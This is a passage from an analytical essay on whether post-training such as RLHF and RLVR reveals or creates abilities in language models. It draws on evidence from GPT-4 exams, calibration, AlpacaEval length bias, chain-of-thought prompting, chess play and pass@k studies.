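The reward model supplies the reward, the β term penalizes moving too far from the starting model, and the γ term rewards continuing to predict ordinary text well. Setting γ to zero gives the version with the full drop in test scores. With a suitable γ, scores improved on all the affected tests and people liked the answers no less. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β instead worked less well, because it reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

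More recent work suggests that the drop in test scores depends on the kind of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning from the same starting models. Supervised training lowered scores on six non-mathematical tests by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. However, the training used mathematics problems, and rewarding correct answers may have different side effects from rewarding answers people like.

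The tax is a minor problem for the third premise, which concerns what post-training added. But "unlocking" is an incomplete description, because the training also weakened some abilities or made them harder to reach.

### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. Both models share a base, so this comparison avoids the main problem with the GPT-3.5 benchmark scores, where the older and newer models often had different bases.

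The result is strong evidence about the knowledge and reasoning that multiple-choice questions test. But these questions state the problem completely, list the possible answers and require only a single letter in reply. Someone who writes to a lawyer about a dispute with a landlord gives neither a complete problem nor a list of answers, so the lawyer has to work out what the client wants, decide which facts matter, and write advice the client can follow.

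Suppose a base model and a tuned model both identify the right legal rule 74 per cent of the time, so their multiple-choice scores are identical. If the base model turns the right rule into usable advice half the time and the tuned model does so 95 per cent of the time, the base model would give usable advice in 37 per cent of cases and the tuned model in 70 per cent.

OpenAI acknowledged that its method of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions, so it could not fairly compare the two versions on the exams' written questions. Gains on some exams may also cancel out losses on others in the average.

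Post-training can make a large difference even to multiple-choice scores. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model was much better. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the wrong answers include the familiar saying that you can't. A base model has learned to predict what people write, so it may choose the saying even if its training data also included text saying that old dogs can learn. RLHF could have taught it to choose the true statement over the common one. The RLHF data may also have included some of the test questions; OpenAI said it had not checked for this.

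OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts from users, and raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2 per cent of the time. This is almost the same as InstructGPT's 71 per cent against prompted GPT-3. Yet GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth, while InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several tests. The two studies used different prompts and raters, but the comparison shows that we can't tell from a preference rate alone whether a model has become better at solving problems.

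### The loss of calibration

Post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration, which the exam average does not measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns an 80 per cent probability are correct. GPT-4's base model was highly calibrated on a sample of MMLU questions, and the post-trained model was much less so.

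This also happens in models other than GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF that can occur even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes it partly to tests that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, so a model never scores lower by guessing.

The finding is compatible with Schulman's recollection that chat models had a better sense of their own limitations, because he was talking about what the models wrote, whereas OpenAI measured the probabilities they gave to the letters A to D. A chatbot may admit ignorance more often in words while its probabilities become less reliable. Most users see only the words, so they might well consider the change an improvement.

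*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and found that the chat model was more sensitive to how a question was worded. This counts somewhat against the view that post-training simply makes a model's knowledge easier to access. The chat model may be much easier to talk to but still give less consistent answers when someone rephrases a factual question.

### Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003

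The most direct evidence about ChatGPT itself comes from comparisons with `text-davinci-003`. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave 805 instructions, such as a request for toys that encourage imaginative play, to `text-davinci-003` and the March 2023 version of `gpt-3.5-turbo`. They asked paid crowdworkers to choose between the two models' answers, and also built an automatic judge from 13 combinations of language models and prompts.

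Some of the same researchers later developed AlpacaEval, which usually uses a single language model as the judge. Its page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, gives results for three such judges. The table shows how often each judge preferred ChatGPT to `text-davinci-003`.

| Judge | Limit on ChatGPT's answers | ChatGPT preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Asked for under 1,000 characters | 52.9 |
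| AlpacaFarm's automatic judge | Asked for under 1,000 characters | 61.4 |
| GPT-4 | None | 86.1 |
| Claude | None | 67.7 |
| ChatGPT | None | 66.1 |

The crowdworkers' 52.9 per cent, with a standard error of 1.7 points, is hard to distinguish from an even split, but GPT-4 overwhelmingly preferred ChatGPT. ChatGPT could therefore seem to be barely an improvement or a huge one, depending on which figure a reader saw.

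Length explains part of the difference. Dubois and colleagues had asked ChatGPT for short answers to make them comparable with other models' answers, and both people and automatic judges tend to favour longer ones. In AlpacaEval's data, when one answer was noticeably longer, people chose it 64 per cent of the time and GPT-4 68 per cent. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the majority of human raters 62 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-4 and 66 per cent for a single human rater.

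The results also depend on the judge. GPT-4 and Claude each compared ChatGPT with the same reference model on the same instructions, but their results differ by 18 points. According to PyPI's page, automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, and crowdworkers often do too.

Another AlpacaFarm result shows that preference can be misleading. Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with answers and then with human feedback. Crowdworkers preferred it to `text-davinci-003` 55.1 per cent of the time, a slightly higher rate than ChatGPT's. The researchers did not believe their model was better than ChatGPT, and attributed the result to the limit on the length of ChatGPT's answers.

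In their example, a model was asked for the five most common causes of stress. Before reinforcement learning, it listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. Afterward, it gave a numbered list and explained each cause. The longer answer shows little additional knowledge, but many people would find it more helpful. The preference for longer answers is therefore not purely a bias, and correcting for length may remove some real improvement.

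According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for its bias toward longer answers because people had a similar bias. They added a correction after it became clear that model developers could exploit the bias to climb the leaderboard. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still raised one model's corrected win rate from 23 to 29 per cent just by changing the requested length.

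These comparisons suggest that ChatGPT's replies were not dramatically better than those of `text-davinci-003` when the replies were of similar length, but `text-davinci-003` had also been through RLHF. Neither comparison includes `text-davinci-002`, the tuned GPT-3.5 model that customers had for most of 2022. Both cover only single replies, so they leave out the multi-turn conversation that ChatGPT's extra training was meant to improve.

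### Whether usability is an ability

On one view, users preferred the tuned models because training made existing abilities easier to access, without adding new ones. Leike and Schulman told Heaven roughly this about ChatGPT, and some outside researchers agreed. About a month after the launch, an NLP researcher wrote in *ChatGPT Dominance* that it was unclear how much ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT, and that the public response was "vastly disproportionate" to the change. The researcher added that outsiders could hardly evaluate ChatGPT rigorously because OpenAI might alter it at any time.

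GPT-4's exam results fit this view. GPT-3 answered the programming question on only half of its attempts, which also fits. If a model can already do something half the time, training it to do so every time arguably makes it more reliable without giving it a new ability.

The opposing view is that working out what someone wants, keeping a conversation on track and asking about an unclear request are abilities in their own right. We regard them as abilities in people, since a human assistant who can make sense of a vague request has a skill that a colleague with the same technical knowledge may lack.

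*Instruction Induction* (2022) measured something close to the first of these skills. Models were given a few pairs of inputs and outputs and asked to write the instruction that connected them. For singular nouns paired with their plurals, a good answer would be to make each word plural. InstructGPT reached at least 75 per cent of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while GPT-3 was far behind people on all of them. Smaller models could not do it even after instruction tuning, so the skill seems to have required both a large model and the right training.

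The experiment used the newest InstructGPT models in the API, and by May 2022 the newest large one was `text-davinci-002`. If the experiment tested that model, its better base model could explain some of the gap.

Another conversational skill, revising an answer after feedback, shows no such gain. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence in response to feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The smaller models mostly failed, so at least on this narrow task, the skill improved with model size but not with tuning.

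ChatGPT rarely asked users to clarify ambiguous requests, so clarifying questions can't explain much of its appeal. OpenAI's launch post listed this as a limitation and said its models usually guessed what the user meant.

If "ability" means only solving clearly stated problems, the evidence supports the third premise. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, and GPT-3.5's base model, when given worked examples, matched the models tuned from it on most benchmarks. But this definition weakens the overhang argument elsewhere, because it leaves out how well ChatGPT understood people, which may be what impressed them.

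The broader definition seems more reasonable, because a user with a vague request either gets useful help or doesn't. The third premise could still be true under this definition, since the base model could have had latent conversational skills. Whether it is true then depends on the elicitation budget. Prompting alone closed about half of GPT-3's gap with InstructGPT, so any customer could get part of what raters liked by writing a good prompt, but nobody has shown that a good prompt could get the rest.

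A better test would have compared ChatGPT with a carefully prompted `code-davinci-002` over whole conversations, using human raters and answers of similar length. Only OpenAI could run this test now, because the base model's shutdown date has passed.

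## Abilities that depended on the prompt: step-by-step reasoning and chess

Some of the best evidence for latent ability in GPT-3.5 models comes from experiments that changed only the prompt. Because the model's parameters stayed the same, new training can't explain a rise in its score. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported a rise from 18 to 79 per cent for `text-davinci-002`, the tuned GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI's customers had for most of 2022.

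A second well-known case came in September 2023, when people found that a new OpenAI model, `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, could play good chess by continuing the written record of a game, while the company's chat models often made illegal moves. This case is harder to interpret because most of the evidence compares different models rather than different prompts for the same model.

### Five words before the answer

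In Wei and colleagues' version of chain-of-thought prompting, somebody had to write out several solved problems for each kind of task. Kojima and colleagues replaced the solved problems with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which they used for every task. In one of their problems, Megan gets 11 sweets from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. How long will the sweets last? The method has two stages:

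1. The first prompt gives the problem, followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continued by working out that Megan had 16 sweets, enough for two days.
2. The second prompt repeats all of that text, including the model's reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed the sentence with "2".

For comparison, the researchers also gave the model the problem followed directly by "The answer (arabic numerals) is". It replied "3 days".

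The added sentence probably helps by changing which continuation is most likely. After "the answer is", the most likely continuation is a number, so the model has to reach the result without writing any intermediate steps. Adding "let's think step by step" makes a worked solution most likely instead, and once the model has written that Megan has 16 sweets, it can use that figure in the next step.

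The table gives the percentage of problems that `text-davinci-002` solved. MultiArith has 600 word problems that take several steps, and GSM8K is harder.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only, immediate answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

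On MultiArith, the elicitation gap is 61 points if the prompt can include only the extra sentence, and 75 points if it can also include worked solutions. Testing with examples that gave only the answers, which was common at the time, would have revealed just 16 of those points.

Luck and copying are poor explanations for the result. The model always picked the most probable token, so it had one attempt at each problem, and the added sentence contains no information about the problem. The researchers also made up a test that required joining the last letters of four randomly chosen names. The model could hardly have memorised the answers, yet its score rose from 0.2 to 57.6 per cent with the added sentence. The researchers also read 50 of the correct MultiArith solutions and found sound reasoning in 94 per cent of them.

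The prompt's wording made a large difference to the score. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone scored 57.5 per cent, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 per cent. A low score could therefore be due to the prompt, as Branwen had noticed with GPT-3's parodies.

### How low the starting point was

The starting score of 17.7 per cent may understate what the model did in ordinary use, which would explain part of the 61-point gap. The comparison prompt pushed the model to answer at once, but a customer who pasted in only the problem might sometimes have got step-by-step working without asking for it.

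On another of the tests, StrategyQA, the extra sentence appeared to help only because the starting score was misleadingly low. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing should get about half right, but the model scored 12.7 per cent without the sentence and 54.8 per cent with it. The prompts ended with "the answer (Yes or No) is", which often failed to produce a usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed the ending to "the answer is", the model scored 54.3 per cent without the extra sentence and 52.3 per cent with it. The same change barely affected the improvement on MultiArith, where the extra sentence still raised the score from 22.7 to 79.3 per cent.

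The method made little difference to arithmetic problems that take only one step, and it lowered the score on a test of common sense from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On MultiArith, the model sometimes reached the right answer but kept calculating and ended with a wrong one. Asked what a restaurant would charge a group of 15 if meals cost $5 and the 8 children in the group ate free, it correctly worked out $35 for the adults, then added the 8 children to get $43.

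However, the researchers limited each reply to 128 tokens, which cut off some solutions, so the model could probably have scored a little higher.

### Who had missed the ability

OpenAI released `text-davinci-002` in March 2022. Kojima and colleagues ran most of their experiments in April and May and published in May, so the five-word method was public within about ten weeks of the model's release and six months before ChatGPT's. Wei and colleagues had described chain-of-thought prompting in January, so researchers already had good reason to expect the model to reason in steps. In 2021, two other researchers had tried a similar sentence on a simple arithmetic problem but had not measured its effect across tasks.

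An obvious objection is that `text-davinci-002` had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model could do. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and `text-davinci-001`. These are the MultiArith scores:

| Prompt | GPT-3 (base model) | `text-davinci-001` (tuned from GPT-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only, immediate answer | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 |
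| Eight examples with worked solutions | 44.3 | 36.8 |

GPT-3's score rose from 3 to 44 per cent without any post-training, so it could evidently do some step-by-step reasoning, even though Fu, Peng and Khot thought it had not been trained on code. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 gained almost nothing from either method, so the prompt alone does not produce the skill.

The comparison between the columns bears on the third premise of the overhang argument, that post-training mostly made existing abilities easier to bring out. The tuned model did somewhat worse than its base model when the prompt included worked solutions, but more than twice as well when it included only the short sentence. On this test, tuning greatly reduced the effort users needed to make but raised the best score only slightly, from 44.3 to 47.8 per cent.

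GPT-3 also shows better than `text-davinci-002` how long an ability can go unnoticed, because it came out in 2020 and Wei and colleagues' paper did not appear until 2022. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, uses chain of thought as an example of a late discovery. He also quotes Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei said that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript, and that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

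The strongest version of the overhang argument requires evidence like Amodei's story, in which neither the developer nor its customers had known about the ability. But the story is about GPT-3 in 2020, and his remark implies that ordinary API customers found the ability without ChatGPT.

### Chess as text to complete

Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A file lists details such as the players' names and ratings, then the numbered moves. In "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", White moves a pawn to the square e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight to f3. A model trained to predict text can play by continuing the record. A program reads the model's move, adds the opponent's reply to the record, and prompts the model for its next move.

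In September 2023, OpenAI released `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, a model that completes text instead of replying to chat messages. On 18 September, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at a rating of around 1800. He had earlier tried to build a chess bot with GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1000, but had "totally failed" despite describing the board and having the model reason in steps. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist and casual player, wrote later that week that the new model could beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves.

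Mathieu Acher made the most thorough early measurements in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), spending about $100 on 878 games. Most were against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, which he set to weaker levels. He prompted the model with the start of a PGN file for an imaginary world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi.

His ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results:

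expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(opponent's lead in rating ÷ 400))

Here a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` scored 32 per cent when Acher counted every game with an illegal move as a loss. By the formula, its opponents were about 130 points stronger. Their ratings averaged roughly 1,825, which puts the model at about 1,700. The table shows the results against Stockfish, scored the same way. Two models completed too few games for a rating.

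| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move (%) | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` | Completion | 439 | 16 | 1,696 |
| `text-davinci-003` | Completion | 52 | 98 | – |
| `gpt-4` | Chat | 94 | 32 | 1,305 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo` | Chat | 30 | 93 | – |

The first row includes games in which Acher had the software choose tokens partly at random. Without that randomness the rating was 1,742, and his overall estimate was 1,750, give or take 50. He considered this good but far from master level.

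Chess games are long, so even a low rate of illegal moves can affect many of them. GPT-4's games averaged 48 moves, and 0.66 per cent of its moves were illegal. At that rate, the chance of at least one illegal move in a game of average length is 1 − 0.9934^48, or about 27 per cent.

The 16 per cent figure overstates how often `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` broke the rules of chess. In most of the 70 affected games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. It nearly always did this when losing as Black, so one could read it as resigning. Acher's prompt also gave the result of the imaginary match as "1-0", which may have encouraged this. Other failures were stray comments or pawn promotions that did not name the new piece. Fewer than 2 per cent of the games contained an impossible move, such as jumping over another piece.

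Memorised games don't fully explain the model's chess ability either. When Acher started games with ten random moves, which quickly produce positions unlike those in normal play, the model made an illegal move in only 2 of 73 games.

### Why the chat models played worse

Acher took his results as the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at a well-defined task. But he also prompted the chat models differently. They tended to reply with explanations when he gave them a PGN file, so he told them to act as a grandmaster and sent each move as a separate message. Their weaker play might come from chat training, from this format, or from different pretraining data.

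Later tests by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight suggest that how well a model plays chess depends heavily on the prompt's format. In November 2024 he tested a range of models against Stockfish and, surprisingly, only `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` did well, as Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) also reported. Willison (2024) describes a follow-up in which Dynomight revised the prompt for GPT-4o, a newer chat model. When GPT-4o was given three examples of suitable replies and repeated the moves so far before choosing its own, it played almost as well as `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`. Of the chess evidence, this result most resembles Kojima and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-4o's parameters did not change.

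One reader of Dynomight's first post bet that OpenAI was secretly passing the moves to a chess engine. That theory fits badly with Acher's results, since an engine would not leave a promotion unfinished. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens also lowered the model's rating by more than 200 points, as one would expect if the model itself was choosing the moves.

Special training on chess is a more serious possibility. OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) discloses in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI presumably chose that cutoff with the model's playing strength in mind. The appendix doesn't mention `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct`, but similar data would explain both its skill and why a PGN prompt suited it. Another of Dynomight's readers suspected that OpenAI had added chess to the model's supervised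 training, in which case some of the skill would have come from post-training.

OpenAI may also have known the result. Acher quotes Boris Power, a member of its technical staff, who wrote that he didn't think anything had been published but that "ELO is around 1800". It is unclear from the quotation which model he meant. Power posted this on X, formerly Twitter, on 11 August 2023, more than five weeks before Slatton's post. The date comes from the post's ID number, which X assigns chronologically.

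The chess case is therefore weak evidence that a model can have an ability nobody knows about, because outsiders discovered this one within days of the model's release and OpenAI had probably known about it already. It is better evidence that an ability can be hard to find in a chat model. GPT-4 had trained on strong players' games, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that base models from the GPT-4 family could solve chess puzzles without further training, with larger models doing better. Yet customers using the chat version found that it often broke the rules of chess.

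### What ChatGPT's users didn't have to type

Neither case shows directly what ChatGPT could do in November 2022. `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` came out ten months later, and OpenAI has not said how closely the two are related. Both are called GPT-3.5, but the name is little evidence of similar ability, because `text-davinci-003` shares it and managed only one legal game in 73 across all of Acher's tests. The chat format can't explain that result, since `text-davinci-003` is also a completion model. If its base model could play chess well, a PGN prompt was not enough to show it.

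ChatGPT had some hidden skill at chess. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* observes that people made funny videos of its illegal moves, but that with the right prompt it played at a rating of around 1000. ChatGPT's launch did not reveal this skill to ordinary users, who mostly saw the illegal moves.

Arithmetic fits the overhang argument better. Post-training could have taught ChatGPT to write out its working without being asked, so users would have benefited from Kojima and colleagues' sentence without having to know it. The results for `text-davinci-001` make this plausible. But those experiments predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how much of ChatGPT's skill at arithmetic came from this habit rather than other changes.

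Most people used ChatGPT for things other than word problems and chess. Someone who wanted a polite email could already get one by asking `text-davinci-002`. If ChatGPT's email was better, we can't infer from a trick that helps with arithmetic whether the older model could have written it too.

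## Whether post-training reveals abilities or creates them

Kojima and colleagues raised the score of `text-davinci-002` without training it further, so the model must already have had the ability. Post-training changes a model's parameters, which makes a higher score harder to interpret. The model may have become more reliable at something it could already do, or it may have learned something new. The third premise of the overhang argument is that OpenAI's post-training mostly made its models more reliable.

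The newer evidence comes mainly from open models, because anyone can download their base versions and compare them with the trained ones.

### Reliability and reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the set of responses a model can practically produce on a limited budget its accessible support. They define capability elicitation as post-training that makes responses in this set more likely, and capability creation as post-training that adds responses to it. Elicitation in this sense includes full post-training as well as prompting and light fine-tuning.

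Their criterion starts from a common training objective, a version of which OpenAI used for InstructGPT: the reward minus β times the drift from the starting model. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one again.

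Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 2 per cent of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.2. The factor for correct answers is exp(5), or about 148, so their probability rises to 75 per cent. That would look like a large improvement on a benchmark, although anyone who sampled 100 answers from the base model would probably have seen a correct one. If the base model's success rate were one in a million, the same training would raise it to only 0.015 per cent, and if it were exactly zero, no reward could raise it.

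Li and Liu call this a free-energy view because physicists use the same formula to describe how a system is more likely to be in low-energy states. Here, high reward corresponds to low energy. They use the physics only to organise their argument. Supervised training also fits the formula, with the example answers in place of the reward. If the examples contain something the base model would never write, the factor needed becomes infinite and the formula breaks down. Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between elicitation and creation.

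Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so Li and Liu sort cases by how hard the behaviour is to reach.

| How the base model stands | Example | What post-training does |
|---|---|---|
| It produces the behaviour in ordinary use | Replying in a requested format | Elicitation: makes the behaviour more consistent |
| It produces the behaviour rarely, but repeated sampling finds it | A correct solution in one attempt out of 50 | Elicitation: makes a rare success common |
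| It would have to get through a series of unlikely steps | A long program that works only after several revisions | Creation, usually with help from search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
| It never produces the behaviour | Stating a fact missing from its training data | Creation, if the training supplies the missing information |

The name of a training method isn't enough to tell whether it reveals abilities or creates them. Supervised training on a stronger model's answers can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only make rare successes common.

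The paper offers definitions but no experiments, and Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to measure accessible support. The result depends on the prompt, the scoring and the number of attempts, as it does when measuring an elicitation gap. A tester who allows ten samples and one who allows 10,000 could disagree about whether the same improvement was creation.

### Learning to follow instructions from few examples

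Some of the best-known evidence for elicitation comes from LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. They fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples of requests and answers, and it became a capable assistant without RLHF. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it what style and format to use with people.

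Later that year, a method called URIAL used no training at all. The researchers gave an untuned base model a prompt containing some general guidance and a few examples of good answers, and the model then replied to new requests much as a tuned assistant would.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied the limits of such training in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*. They trained weaker open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style and impressed human raters, but did not pick up its knowledge.

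These results suggest that a model needs little training after pretraining to learn a style, but much more to gain broad knowledge. That supports the view that ChatGPT's knowledge came from its base model. The results are weaker evidence about skills that are neither style nor knowledge, such as working out what a vague request means. Human preference was also an important part of the evidence for LIMA, and Gudibande and colleagues found that raters can easily mistake good style for ability.

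### Base models and expert questions about language

A more recent benchmark seems to contradict the superficial alignment hypothesis. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 open-ended questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. One question quotes a speech from *Othello* and asks how the speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions. The ideal answer points out that he has no suspicions yet, and that "wretch" was a term of endearment at the time.

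Experts scored each answer from 0 to 2. The table gives the scores for two families of models on the 222 questions in the main comparison, as percentages of the maximum.

| Family | Base model | General post-trained model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 2.5 | 34.9 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7 | 40.5 | 49.1 |

The base models could do almost none of the analysis, but the scores are compatible with post-training either eliciting the ability or creating it. In their abstract, Foster and colleagues describe post-training as making linguistic knowledge accessible and usable, which is elicitation. They later argue that it adds linguistic skills piecemeal, which is creation.

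The prompts may well have failed to draw out what the base models could do. Each model saw one question at a time, with no worked examples, and the base models had shorter output limits. A base model might follow a question about *Othello* with another exam question instead of answering it. On one of Ye and colleagues' tests, three worked examples roughly doubled the score of GPT-3.5's base model.

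Blank answers explain little of the gap. The Ministral base model left 22 questions blank, but when Foster and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered, both base models still scored 2.9 per cent. In a second run, with up to ten rewordings of each question, both produced text every time, and an AI judge still gave them less than 8 per cent. However, rewording a question doesn't show a model what a good answer looks like, and producing text doesn't prove that the model was attempting the task.

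Earlier work cited by Foster and colleagues also suggests that base models already had some of the knowledge. Hu and Levy (2023) found that language models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more reliably when researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences than when they asked the models directly. A base model could be similarly sensitive to ambiguity without being able to explain it. But LALA requires an explanation, so a model that can never write one lacks part of what the test measures.

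A fairer test would put several questions and expert answers in the prompt, give all the models the same output limit, and sample each base model many times. If the base models then reached 30 per cent, their original scores would mostly reflect poor prompting. If they stayed near 3 per cent, it would be much more plausible that post-training creates the ability. LALA shows that these base models are nearly useless for the task in ordinary use, but how much latent ability they have will remain unclear until somebody runs that test.

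### Many attempts at the same problem

The debate about reasoning has better experiments because researchers can check answers automatically and sample a base model hundreds of times. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of check during training. For example, the model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and training makes the solutions with the right final answer more likely. The method became prominent with the reasoning models OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

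Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR extends the range of problems a model can solve. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR alone. Most of the base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME, a difficult American school competition.

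With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models solved more problems than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. Even RLVR models known for strong AIME results eventually fell behind their base models, after starting up to nearly 30 points ahead.

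Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. Given 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only one.

Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their own training runs. The average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that RLVR made models find correct solutions more efficiently but did not give them new ways to reason.

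Yue and colleagues put the base models at a disadvantage in the comparison by giving them no worked examples, and the models' replies were often badly formatted or made no sense. A better prompt might have shown that the base models could solve even more problems.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. On AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the RLVR model.

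Luck therefore helped both kinds of model a little, but it can't account for most of the base models' successes on these problems. The AIME check is too small to establish much more. The programming results followed the same pattern, and they give further support because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. But the starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training, so the results don't show what a base model could do.

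There is less evidence for the stronger claim that the base model could already produce every solution the RLVR models wrote. Yue and colleagues measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, but only for two AIME problems.

They also tested a distilled model, which had been trained on solutions written by R1. It beat its base model however many attempts the two were given, so supervised training had extended the range of problems it could solve. Gudibande and colleagues, by contrast, found that imitating ChatGPT transferred little besides style. A likely reason is that R1's solutions include long stretches of working. A model can learn a method from those, but it learns little from a short factual answer beyond the fact itself.

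### Rewards that contain no information

Striking evidence for elicitation comes from Shao and colleagues (2025), who trained models with random rewards, given regardless of whether their answers were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

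Random rewards can't teach a model which solutions are right, so if they produce almost three-quarters of the improvement, that part must come from something the model already had. But other model families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse, and the improvement largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- The training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, and this limit may favour habits that are already common. Qwen's habit of reasoning in a style like computer code happens to help with mathematics.
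- Qwen may have seen the test during pretraining. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Stronger models may benefit more, whatever family they come from. Some researchers calculated that the effect of the limit on updates was too small to matter, and found gains in models other than Qwen.

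The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledged that contamination was possible because the training and validation problems in the original MATH collection were so similar.

If the model was partly recalling memorised problems, the training elicited recall rather than reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues' results are also less certain for this reason, since most of the models they tested were from the Qwen family. But they found the same trend in Llama 3.1, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it.

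*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure dormant ability. The paper describes training an OLMo-2 model on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and the same was true of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The instruction could therefore bring out behaviour that training then reinforced, even when neither the reward nor the question contained any useful information.

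### Longer training

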